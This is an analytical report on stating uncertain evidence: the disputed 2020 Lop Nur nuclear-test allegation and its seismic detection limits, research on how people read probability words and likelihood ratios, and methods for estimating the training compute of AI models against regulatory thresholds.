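An earlier CTBTO statement had encouraged his mistake. In October 2025, Floyd (2025) said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". If this were true, a non-detection would prove that there was no test. By 23 February 2026, Floyd (2026) was more cautious, saying in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* that the CTBTO could not determine the origin of everything the system detects. In April he told reporters, including Rudaw's, that the CTBTO was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

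The threshold is a simplification. Kitov notes that the network is more sensitive in some regions than in others. Liang cites two experts from Livermore who wrote in 2020 that, at known test sites, comparison with recordings of old explosions might reveal new ones of only a few tons. Decoupling makes explosions harder to detect. Yeaw's estimate of 10 tonnes assumed an explosion packed tightly into hard rock, although he and DiNanno had said that China used decoupling. If they were right, the true yield was larger than the estimate.

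| Place of the explosion | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield if 10 tonnes was apparent |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in hard rock | None | 10 tonnes |
| Long cavity, like a tunnel | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt, best result on record | 70 times | 700 tonnes |

The figures for a long cavity are Kitov's and come from chemical explosions. Liang takes the others from a 2012 report by the US National Academies. It is uncertain which row might apply to Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake and therefore suitable for decoupling, while Liang says China's known tests there were in granite or other rock.

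The last row exceeds the CTBTO's threshold, so the statement that the network can detect tests above 500 tonnes holds only for tests that are not decoupled. Decoupling has practical limits, however. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1-kiloton test requires a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and warns that vaporised rock and debris could escape through cracks unless the cavity is in thick salt.

The CTBTO can sometimes report more than a non-detection. In late 2024, people on social media claimed that two seismic events in northern Iran were secret nuclear tests. According to Rudaw, Floyd said that his colleagues had found them "entirely consistent with natural seismic events". This finding about the events' cause was much stronger evidence against a test than a non-detection would have been.

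### Satellite images, waveforms and a German analysis

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, looked for other traces of the alleged test by comparing satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, but noted that China could have tested in another part of the very large site, or in these tunnels without leaving marks that a satellite could see. They concluded that the images neither supported nor disproved the US claim.

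They also searched public earthquake databases and found no event at Lop Nur that day. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away and 10 kilometres deep. Judging by its time, this was the one event in the CTBTO's bulletin, which lists its magnitude as 3.87. That difference in magnitude would be enough to double an estimate of yield. Finding no event at Lop Nur is only weak evidence against the alleged test, because such databases leave out most events of magnitude 2.75.

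Kitov tried a more sensitive method, waveform cross-correlation, which compares the shapes of new recordings with those of known events and can detect signals otherwise hidden by noise. In recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020, he found 30 small events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the day, which suggests mining and other industry. Analysts had not yet checked these automatic results, and Kitov, who knew the date of the alleged test but not the time, did not identify any of the events as a nuclear explosion. The method also works best near places with earlier recorded events, so it could miss an explosion somewhere new. Small events are common in this part of China, at about ten a day, so detecting one on a given date is only weak evidence of a nuclear test.

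*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published in August by the German research institute SWP, calls the available evidence "inconclusive" but advises the German government to take the allegation seriously. Some of its descriptions are considerably firmer than those of the CTBTO and NORSAR. It calls the two seismic events "explosions" and places them beneath the test site, whereas Osugi puts Floyd's coordinates well over a hundred kilometres away.

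SWP sees the double signal as a further reason for suspicion, since an explosion in a cavity can make the roof collapse seconds later. Stone (2026), in *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, mentions the same possibility but adds that earthquakes alone can also produce closely spaced jolts. A collapse would have to happen where the explosion did, but Floyd's two sets of coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart. The signals are so weak that the true locations could be much closer together, so the coordinates neither support nor rule out a collapse.

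SWP's argument from yield is circular. SWP assumes that the explosion was decoupled, multiplies 10 tonnes by 20 to 40, and concludes that the explosion was probably nuclear because 200 to 400 tonnes is too much for a permitted experiment. But the only public reason to assume decoupling is the US allegation that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the estimate is 10 tonnes, or 5 tonnes of conventional explosive.

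The institute's claims about China's secrecy are better supported. China declined an American invitation to observe the Nevada test site, and Yeaw said that it had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States accepts near Nevada. China might have refused for other military reasons even if it had no secret tests to hide. But it has helped to keep evidence scarce, so it cannot expect others to treat a lack of evidence as proof of innocence.

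On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing that the United States suspects in China. Researchers know exactly what exploded in such an experiment, and in what sort of cavity, so the reference data may eventually help them learn which features of a weak signal indicate decoupling.

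### Matching the verb to the evidence

ODNI's best wording was in its first notice of 2013, which described a signal and claimed only what the signal supported. A similar notice about 22 June 2020 would have said that a station in Kazakhstan recorded a small seismic event with some features of an explosion. Each stronger claim requires a further kind of evidence. Analysts can write that the event "was probably an explosion" if they have compared it with known explosions and earthquakes, which Yeaw said they had done. They also need a reason to exclude conventional explosives before they write that China "probably conducted a nuclear test", and they need evidence like the radioactive debris detected in 2006 before they use "confirms".

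The US government could have protected its secret sources and still been clear about these steps:

- On 22 June 2020 a station in Kazakhstan recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 from the region of Lop Nur. It was probably an explosion.
- The seismic data cannot show whether the explosion was nuclear. We judge from other intelligence, which we cannot publish, that it very likely was.

"Very likely" is a placeholder, since only the agencies know whether they have other evidence and how good it is. If they have none, the second point would consist of only its first sentence, and listeners in Geneva would have known how much to trust the claim.

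For the CTBTO, the main improvement would be to put the limits of the network into the same sentence as the non-detection, where an ambassador could not so easily leave them out:

- Our stations detected two very small seismic events near the time in question. They were too small for us to tell whether they were explosions or earthquakes.
- We would expect to have identified a nuclear test of more than about 500 tonnes, unless it was decoupled. We cannot exclude a smaller test.

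If nobody at the CTBTO had examined the relevant few seconds of data by 6 February, Floyd could not have included the first of these points in his statement that day. He could still have included the second, which would have made the correction on 17 February unnecessary.

More seismic analysis might strengthen the judgment that the event was "probably an explosion", but it could not show that the explosion was nuclear. Any xenon from June 2020 decayed long ago. Any longer-lived debris would still be underground. Inspectors could look for it under the treaty, but only once the treaty is in force.

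## How readers interpret graded statements

A more careful statement about the Lop Nur event would help only if its readers understood "probably" and "very likely" as the writer did. Psychologists have tested such wording on members of the public, mock jurors and national security officials. Readers differ greatly in how they interpret probability words, but much less when a percentage appears next to the word. They have more trouble with likelihood ratios, and when told that evidence weakly supports a claim, many take it as a reason to doubt the claim.

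### What readers think "likely" means

One reader may take "likely" to mean a probability of at least 50 percent and another at least 75 percent, according to the 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Official scales also define the word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) lists "likely" as 60 to 90 percent for NATO and 66 to 100 percent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. A US intelligence agency would call a claim with a probability of 57 percent "likely", but NATO and the IPCC would not.

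In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked 223 volunteers to interpret 13 sentences from IPCC reports. Fordham University reports that the volunteers usually took the probability words as less extreme than the scientists had intended. Budescu's team later found the same pattern in 24 countries. In one sentence, the IPCC wrote that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent, which on its scale means a probability above 90 percent. Most readers took it to mean about 70 percent, according to Fordham University.

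### Percentages in a table or in the sentence

An agency could attach its official scale to every report. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether this helps. They showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australians, eight sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. A second could open a table of the official percentages through a link, a third could see the percentages by moving the mouse over the word, and a fourth read them in brackets in the sentence. All participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant.

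The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader's range is 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the two together span 19 points and share 10 of them, an overlap of 53 percent.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
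| Percentages on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Percentages in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the readers with a link opened the table. Those who did opened it for an average of just two of the eight sentences, which may be why their average overlap was only 44 percent. Readers who saw the percentages in brackets didn't have to look them up, but their task was also easier because they could copy the range in front of them. The experiment shows that readers accept the percentages as the meaning of the word, but it doesn't show that they would remember them when making a decision.

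The climate experiments had similar results. Wintle and colleagues cite one by Budescu's team in which 21 percent of best estimates fitted the IPCC's scale when readers saw only words, 19 percent when they could consult a table, and 30 percent when the numbers were in the sentence. All three figures are low, possibly because the IPCC's ranges overlap. "Likely" covers everything above 66 percent, including what the IPCC would call "very likely". Participants also interpreted the words differently depending on their politics and their beliefs about climate change, so some estimates may reflect disagreement with the scientists.

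Readers interpreted negative words less consistently than positive ones. In the Wintle experiment, the standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely", so an analyst who writes "unlikely" has even more reason to add a number.

Another remedy is to change the scale to fit its readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from the way people already use the words, and found that readers understood these better than the official climate and intelligence scales. How much an agency would gain is uncertain, because the intelligence scale was based on a small group of Canadian analysts. Their usage did not match the official scales, whereas the larger lay sample in the Wintle study came reasonably close to the US scale. Even the Wintle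 participants took "almost certainly" to mean a lower probability than the official one, so a new scale alone may not be enough for extreme probabilities.

Analysts often object that numbers make a judgement look more scientific than it is. Alan Barnes encountered this objection in a Canadian intelligence unit, where he promoted phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)" from 2004 to 2011. He reported that the analysts became used to the numbers and paid more attention to their estimates.

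### What officials do with probabilities

Critics of numerical estimates also fear that exact figures will encourage leaders to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials at two US military colleges, most of them officers, and on about 3,000 people recruited online. In one scenario, analysts thought it "likely" that a terrorist group was holding three hostages in a compound, and "very likely" that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were there. Other participants read the same scenario with "65 percent" and "80 percent" instead. Everyone rated their support for a rescue mission and for waiting for more information on a seven-point scale.

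At one college, 199 officials read only this story. Their average support for the mission was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The 208 officials at the other college read more and less promising versions of stories about the hostages, a drone strike and military aid. Over all these stories, numbers reduced their support for action by just 0.10, which could easily be chance. But for the version of the hostage story that the first group had read, the drop was 0.92, close to the drop at the first college. The online participants were 0.45 points more cautious overall with numbers. Numbers did not make any of the three groups bolder overall, and how much more cautious numbers made officials seems to depend on the case.

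The hostage story suggests a possible reason. The mission succeeds only if the hostages are there and the soldiers can get them out. The probability of both is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent. Readers given the numbers could work this out, but readers given the words had only "likely" and "very likely," which both sound encouraging and are hard to multiply. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution came from better reasoning or from a dislike of acting on numbers.

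Participants did worse with numbers when they had to produce the estimates themselves. The same study asked officials questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had an average error score 14 percent worse than those who chose from seven probability words, mainly because they gave extreme answers more often. The worst estimators accounted for most of the difference, and the better half did equally well with either format.

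A much larger study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found overconfidence whether officials used words or numbers. Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Claims they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and claims they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time. Friedman concludes that choosing words or numbers makes little difference to this bias, whereas the 2017 experiment found that numbers made it worse. An agency that wants numbers in its reports should therefore check how well its analysts estimate probabilities.

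The officials were also too ready to believe whichever claim they were given. Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they came to 110. An official who asks only whether a company exceeded a compute threshold may start with a similar bias towards yes.

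Some officials spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence before they began. Their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. This is a real improvement for so little effort, but they would have had a lower error score, 0.250, if they had answered "50 percent" to every question.

These surveys measured quick intuition, and officials usually put more thought into their work. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts wrote on the job. Those forecasts were too cautious. They came from only one division, so they do not show that officials in general are underconfident at work. But they are a reason not to treat the survey figures as error rates for finished intelligence reports.

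### Confidence and the decision to wait

Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that "confidence" mixes three questions, also tested whether officials use the answer to each one. They gave 223 officials at the US National War College three stories, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a ban on air travel. In the hostage story, the probability that the hostages were in the compound was 60 or 75 percent. The analysts had either "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence, disagreed a little or a lot, and did or did not expect further investigation to change their estimate substantially.

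Probability, disagreement and the prospect of new information each affected the officials' support for action. The amount of reliable evidence had a weaker effect on support, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it did influence how hard the officials thought the action would be to defend in public. Their willingness to wait, on a seven-point scale, followed a sensible pattern:

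| | Estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree a lot | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials' willingness to act rose markedly only when the analysts largely agreed and had little more to learn. The experiment had no group that read only the usual confidence levels, so it cannot show whether such a group would have chosen differently.

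Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against using such experiments to predict how many officials would support a real operation, because a real decision involves many other pressures. The comparison between two wordings is more informative than the level of support. Real decisions also provide some evidence. When intelligence officials first told President Obama in autumn 2010 that Osama bin Laden might be in Abbottabad, he asked them to look for other ways to investigate the compound. By the following spring they had run out of ways to learn more, and delay risked alerting the people inside. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed was the prospect of new information, and this change proved decisive.

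### Likelihood ratios in court

Most research on how people understand likelihood ratios concerns criminal trials. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers, most of them based on written cases. Many of the experiments compared the odds of guilt participants gave before and after the expert's evidence. Someone who moves from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1 has treated the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 8. Participants often treated a ratio of 1 million as if it were less than 10.

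This looks like a gross misunderstanding, but the design of the experiments partly explains it. Some experiments accepted only answers from 0 to 100 percent. Moving from 1 to 99 percent implies a ratio of 9,801, so participants who used whole numbers and avoided 0 and 100 percent could not express a ratio of 1 million. Many experiments also asked about guilt, although the expert had spoken only about where a sample came from, and a suspect can leave a shoeprint without committing the crime.

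Jurors may also suspect the laboratory of making a mistake. Suppose that a stranger's DNA would match by coincidence once in a million, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand. The likelihood ratio for a reported match is then about 1,000. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, asked 541 online participants how probable they thought a coincidental match, a laboratory error and planted evidence were. Participants gave DNA evidence about as much weight as their answers implied, but gave shoeprint evidence less, even though the expert used the same statistics for both. Readers of AI model forensics might similarly give an unfamiliar test less weight than their own beliefs imply.

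Readers may also sort likelihood ratios into two groups, small and large. In one experiment in the review, participants gave similar probabilities after hearing a ratio of 5 or 55, and higher but again similar ones for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the boundary lies between 100 and 450. If so, improving a test enough to raise its likelihood ratio from 10 to 90 may not make readers take it more seriously.

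### When weak support counts against a claim

Readers can mistake weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with undergraduates and online participants. According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from NASW, an association of science writers, mock jurors who heard a likelihood ratio of 4.5 became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty. When the expert instead described the same evidence as "weak or limited" support, they became less inclined to think so. Martire and her colleagues call this the weak-evidence effect.

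In a follow-up study that Morrison and colleagues describe, 64 percent of participants made this mistake when they saw only the words. The share fell to 32 percent when they could also see the whole scale of phrases with their ratios, and to 13 percent when they saw only a number. Participants may have taken "weak" as a criticism of the prosecution's case. In one of the 2013 experiments, "weak or limited" support for the defendant's innocence did not backfire in the same way.

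Numbers bring a different risk. A reader may mistake the likelihood ratio for the odds that the claim is true, an error that lawyers and psychologists call the prosecutor's fallacy. A regulator who read the imaginary compute test's likelihood ratio of 18 as odds of 18 to 1 would expect about 95 percent of the flags among the models on the public website to be correct, when only 27 percent were.

Estimates of how often people make this mistake conflict sharply.

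| Study | Task | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nance and Morris, 2002 | Give a probability after hearing the expert | 8% with a likelihood ratio |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2025 | Give odds before and after video testimony | 13% with an explanation of the ratio, 17% without |
| Thompson and Newman, 2015 | Judge whether two fallacious statements are correct | 86% with a likelihood ratio, 26% with words |
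| Bali and colleagues, 2021 | Judge whether one fallacious statement is correct | 93% with a likelihood ratio, 84% with words |

The high rates come from tasks in which participants judged a ready-made statement. Many probably approved it because it resembled what the expert had told them, as Morrison and colleagues suggest. The lower rates are better estimates of how often people make the mistake unprompted. But the high rates are also a warning, because a journalist or lobbyist may well offer an official such a statement.

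Having an expert explain a likelihood ratio does little to help lay people use it correctly. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed participants a video in which an expert did or did not explain what the ratio meant. They set aside apparently correct answers from people who had started at even odds, because the fallacy and the correct calculation then give the same result. That left 7 of 232 participants who used the ratio correctly after an explanation, and 2 of 272 without one.

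The format of a conclusion may matter less in a full report than in a short extract. *Current state*, a 2026 review on DNA evidence, describes an experiment by Agnes Bali and Kristy Martire in which lay readers received an entire expert report. The format made no significant difference, whether the conclusion was a likelihood ratio, a verbal phrase, the probability of a chance match or a plain category. This conflicts with earlier studies, possibly because the rest of the report outweighed the effect of a single phrase. Officials who see only a two-sentence summary would not have that context.

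### Wording that the experiments support

The participants read about hostages, climate change and shoeprints, and most of the experiments on likelihood ratios used lay people. Their results may not carry over exactly to ministers or to findings about AI models. They still favour some practices over others:

- Put the percentage in the same sentence as the probability word, as in "unlikely (20 to 30 percent)". A table at the back of the report is a poor substitute.
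- Avoid "weak support" on its own. Give the number and the direction, for example: "This result is five times as probable if the uranium came from plant A, so it makes plant A a more probable source."
- Do the calculation for the reader: "If the probability was 20 percent before the test, it is now about 56 percent." None of these experiments tested this sentence, but so few participants used a ratio correctly that it seems unwise to leave the arithmetic to them.
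- Give every serious explanation its own probability and make sure that the total is 100 percent. This may counteract the tendency to believe whichever claim comes first.
- Replace a bare confidence level with plain statements about the evidence, any disagreement among the analysts, and whether more work could change the estimate.
- Show analysts their own past errors before asking them for percentages.

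## Stating an estimate of training compute

An analyst who wants to write "likely (60 to 70 percent)" about a compute threshold needs an estimate of the model's training compute and some idea of how wrong it could be. Anyone can count a released model's parameters (its individual weights), but the estimate also depends on how many tokens (fragments of text) the developer trained it on, and the weights contain no record of that. Analysts have to take the token count from the developer, or infer the compute from test scores or statistical traces in the weights.

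### The formula and its inputs

For most language models, analysts use this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed during training. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group's public database of AI models, explains the factor of 6. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

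In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for any given token, and N counts only those, so even an exact total can be the wrong N. *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the active count when it applies the formula to open models. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) gives a total of 748.5 billion parameters for a released DeepSeek model, read from the shapes of its stored tables. Of these, 544 billion belong to experts, most of which are idle at any moment, and another 197 billion belong to a memory component called Engram. An earlier count of 754.6 billion also included numbers that only describe the storage format.

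D counts every token processed, including repeats. One model described in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) made 164 passes through a collection of 61 billion tokens, so D was about 10 trillion. An analyst who used the size of the collection as D would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. Some developers never publish D. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) still lists its total training tokens as undisclosed.

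Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. *ÜberWeb* lists three models with 8 billion parameters each, trained on 1, 15 and 36 trillion tokens. Their training compute ranges from 4.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a 36-fold difference. Large surveys such as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) take the missing details from developers' papers and model cards (the descriptions published with a model). Estimates that rely on developers' own reports are useful, but they cannot show that a developer has understated its training.

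If a developer reports chip time, an analyst can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because developers often omit this share, which is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs. The European Commission accepts both methods. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it uses 370,000 chip hours, assumes that the chips ran at half their peak speed, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model is probably Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, whose model card reports the same number of chip hours. *ÜberWeb* estimates 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama-3.2-1B, based on its 9 trillion training tokens.

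The two figures differ by a factor of 12. If the lower one covers all the work, the chips ran at about 4 percent of their peak. Either they were that inefficient or some of the chip time went to work that the formula does not count. When a developer discloses both chip time and tokens, an analyst should calculate both estimates and report any such disagreement.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula 6ND covers the tokens that change the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from those that score well. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, whether or not the developer trains on the attempt. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on the best tenth. The training takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but generating the attempts takes another 8 × 10^24. An analyst who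 applies 6ND to the tokens used for training misses more than three quarters of the total.

The European Commission's legal total is broader than 6ND, but it also has exclusions.

| Computation | In 6ND for the main run? | In the Commission's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | No | Yes |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | No | Yes, as a general rule |
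| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | No | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | No |
| Training reward models, which score attempts | No | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | No |

The items in rows marked "No" and "Yes" can only raise the legal total above the 6ND estimate. The analyst should therefore state whether a figure covers only the main run or everything the law counts. If it covers only the main run, the analyst should add that the legal total may be higher.

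### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In early 2025, many people mistook a narrow cost figure from the Chinese company DeepSeek for a broad one. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments.

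In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many commentators treated roughly $6 million as the cost of matching the best American models, although that figure did not include DeepSeek's staff, its failed experiments or the additional training that turned V3 into R1. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips.

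The narrow figure leaves out exploratory research, as the Commission does, so it is much closer to what a regulator needs for a compute threshold. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reported chip hours give about the same result if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Both estimates are well below 10^25, although any private synthetic data would add to them.

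DeepSeek stated the exclusion, but readers could easily quote the number without it, as China's ambassador quoted the CTBTO's non-detection without the 500-tonne limit. A safer sentence would have been: "The final training run of V3 would cost about $5.6 million in rented chips, which is only part of what we spent to develop it."

### Traces of training in the weights

Several recent methods recover information about a model's training data without the developer's help, but most recover the mix of data rather than its quantity.

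*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the list of tokens that developers publish with a model. The usual program for building this list starts with the most frequent combinations of characters, so a token's position indicates how common it was. In the paper's tests, the estimated shares were off by as little as 3 percent on average. But a collection twice as large with the same proportions would produce the same list, so the method cannot determine D. Developers may also build the list from different text than they use for training.

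*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from to estimate what share of the additional training data came from each category. The average error was 4.6 percentage points on BERT, a small older model, and 10.4 on GPT-2, not far below the 15.4 points from guessing equal shares. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) selects substitute data that trains a model to similar performance. Both papers concern the kind of training data, not the amount.

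In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), Salama, Kahana and colleagues used a model's weights to estimate how many images it had been trained on, though only for very small training runs. They studied image generators that had received a little extra training through LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. The fewer images the developer uses, the more the model overfits and the larger the added weights become. For sets of one to six images, the method was off by 0.36 images on average. When it had to choose between 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 images, it was right 92 percent of the time. The researchers had trained similar models themselves for comparison, which only a few large companies could afford to do for a frontier model.

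The main proposal for large language models uses quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and makes its predictions slightly worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that this damage grows with the number of training tokens, and proposes it as a measure of how fully a model has been trained. In the paper's formula, which is based on more than 1,500 quantized versions of models with up to 12 billion parameters and 206 billion training tokens, the damage rises with roughly the square root of the token count. Estimating the token count from the damage therefore magnifies any error. If the damage is off by a factor of 2, the token count is off by a factor of 3.7.

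*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) later showed a more serious problem by measuring the damage from quantization throughout the training of public models with up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion tokens of training data. The damage depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In SmolLM3, it stayed fairly constant for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate towards the end.

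Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate came down, all the models showed similar damage, despite the tenfold difference in training. With a more gradual schedule, the damage varied with the amount of training, but changing the peak learning rate had a larger effect. An analyst who doesn't know the schedule therefore cannot estimate the token count from the damage.

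Other traces have similar weaknesses. *Diffract* (2026) reports that the overall size of the weights peaks at around 100 billion tokens and then falls, so the same value can occur at two very different stages of training. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical pattern in the weights that hardly changes after the main training run. The pattern is therefore useful for tracing a model's origin, but it would reveal little about a long period of reinforcement learning.

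None of these studies shows that an analyst can recover a frontier model's token count from its weights. Until someone does so on models with known totals, a regulator can use such traces as a reason to ask questions, but not as support for a figure in FLOP. A developer might also hide some of the traces, so their absence would be weak evidence that no extra training took place.

### Inferring compute from test scores

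Epoch AI has a method for the spot check that Erben and colleagues suggested. The method fits a curve to the test scores of models with known compute and uses the curve to estimate the compute that a new model's score would normally require. It combines many tests and, where possible, compares the new model only with models of similar efficiency.

The efficiency of a new model is the main source of error. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, a model that answers half the questions correctly would be expected to reach about 69 percent with ten times the compute. A developer can achieve the same gain in other ways, such as by using better data. Even after the researchers allowed for the developer and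 the release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 41-fold gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log10, or a factor of 4 in either direction. For a difficult mathematics test, the gap was 186-fold and the standard deviation would be about 0.9. Combining tests should reduce the error somewhat, but an analyst may know less about a new developer than Mertens and colleagues knew about the companies in their data.

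Some of the errors have a known direction. The same study found that shared technical progress had made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period, so a curve based on old models will overestimate the compute of new ones. Distillation has a similar effect, because it can raise a model's scores using a parent model whose training the Commission does not count.

For a model with private weights, the analyst may not know N either. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate N from how well a model completes famous texts.

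### Epoch AI's grades and the Commission's margin

Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three grades, each defined by a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Its *Changelog* dates this definition to June 2024.

| Grade | 90% range | Standard deviation in log10 | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | About 0.3 | The developer reported the compute, or the details needed to calculate it |
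| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | About 0.6 | Some important details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | About 0.9 | Credible guesses about unreported details, as for GPT-4 |

The standard deviations assume a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The grade names are easy to misunderstand because an estimate graded "Likely" can show that a model is *unlikely* to have crossed a threshold. An analyst who borrows these grades should quote the range and leave out the name.

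The ranges may also be too narrow in some cases. Both estimates for Llama-3.2-1B are based on the kind of disclosure that normally earns the grade "Confident". But they differ by a factor of 12, so at least one must be off by more than a factor of 3, because two figures within a factor of 3 of the truth can differ by at most a factor of 9.

The European Commission's margin of 30 percent is much stricter because it applies to providers, who have their own records. Providers may choose their method but must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines do not specify how often the true value should fall within the margin. Outside analysts can rarely come close to a 30 percent margin. For an estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, that margin runs from 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, while the range for Epoch's best grade runs from 4.7 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^25.

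### From an estimate to a probability word

Suppose a developer releases a model with 400 billion active parameters, and the best available figure for its training data is 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommended.

On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is 25.56. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 1.85 standard deviations above the lower threshold, so the chance that the true value exceeds that threshold is about 97 percent. The same calculation for the other cases, with the official US probability words, gives these sentences:

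| Standard deviation | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | "Training almost certainly took more than 10^25 FLOP (about 97 percent)." | "Training is very unlikely to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP (about 7 percent)." |
| 0.6 | "Training very likely took more than 10^25 FLOP (about 82 percent)." | "Training is unlikely to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP (about 23 percent)." |

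All four sentences describe the same estimate. A larger error lowers the probability that the model crossed the lower threshold, but more than triples the probability that it crossed the higher one. An official who hears that an estimate has become less certain may not expect this. A small change in the error can also change the wording. With a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 0.6, the 82 percent would become 79, and "very likely" would become "likely".

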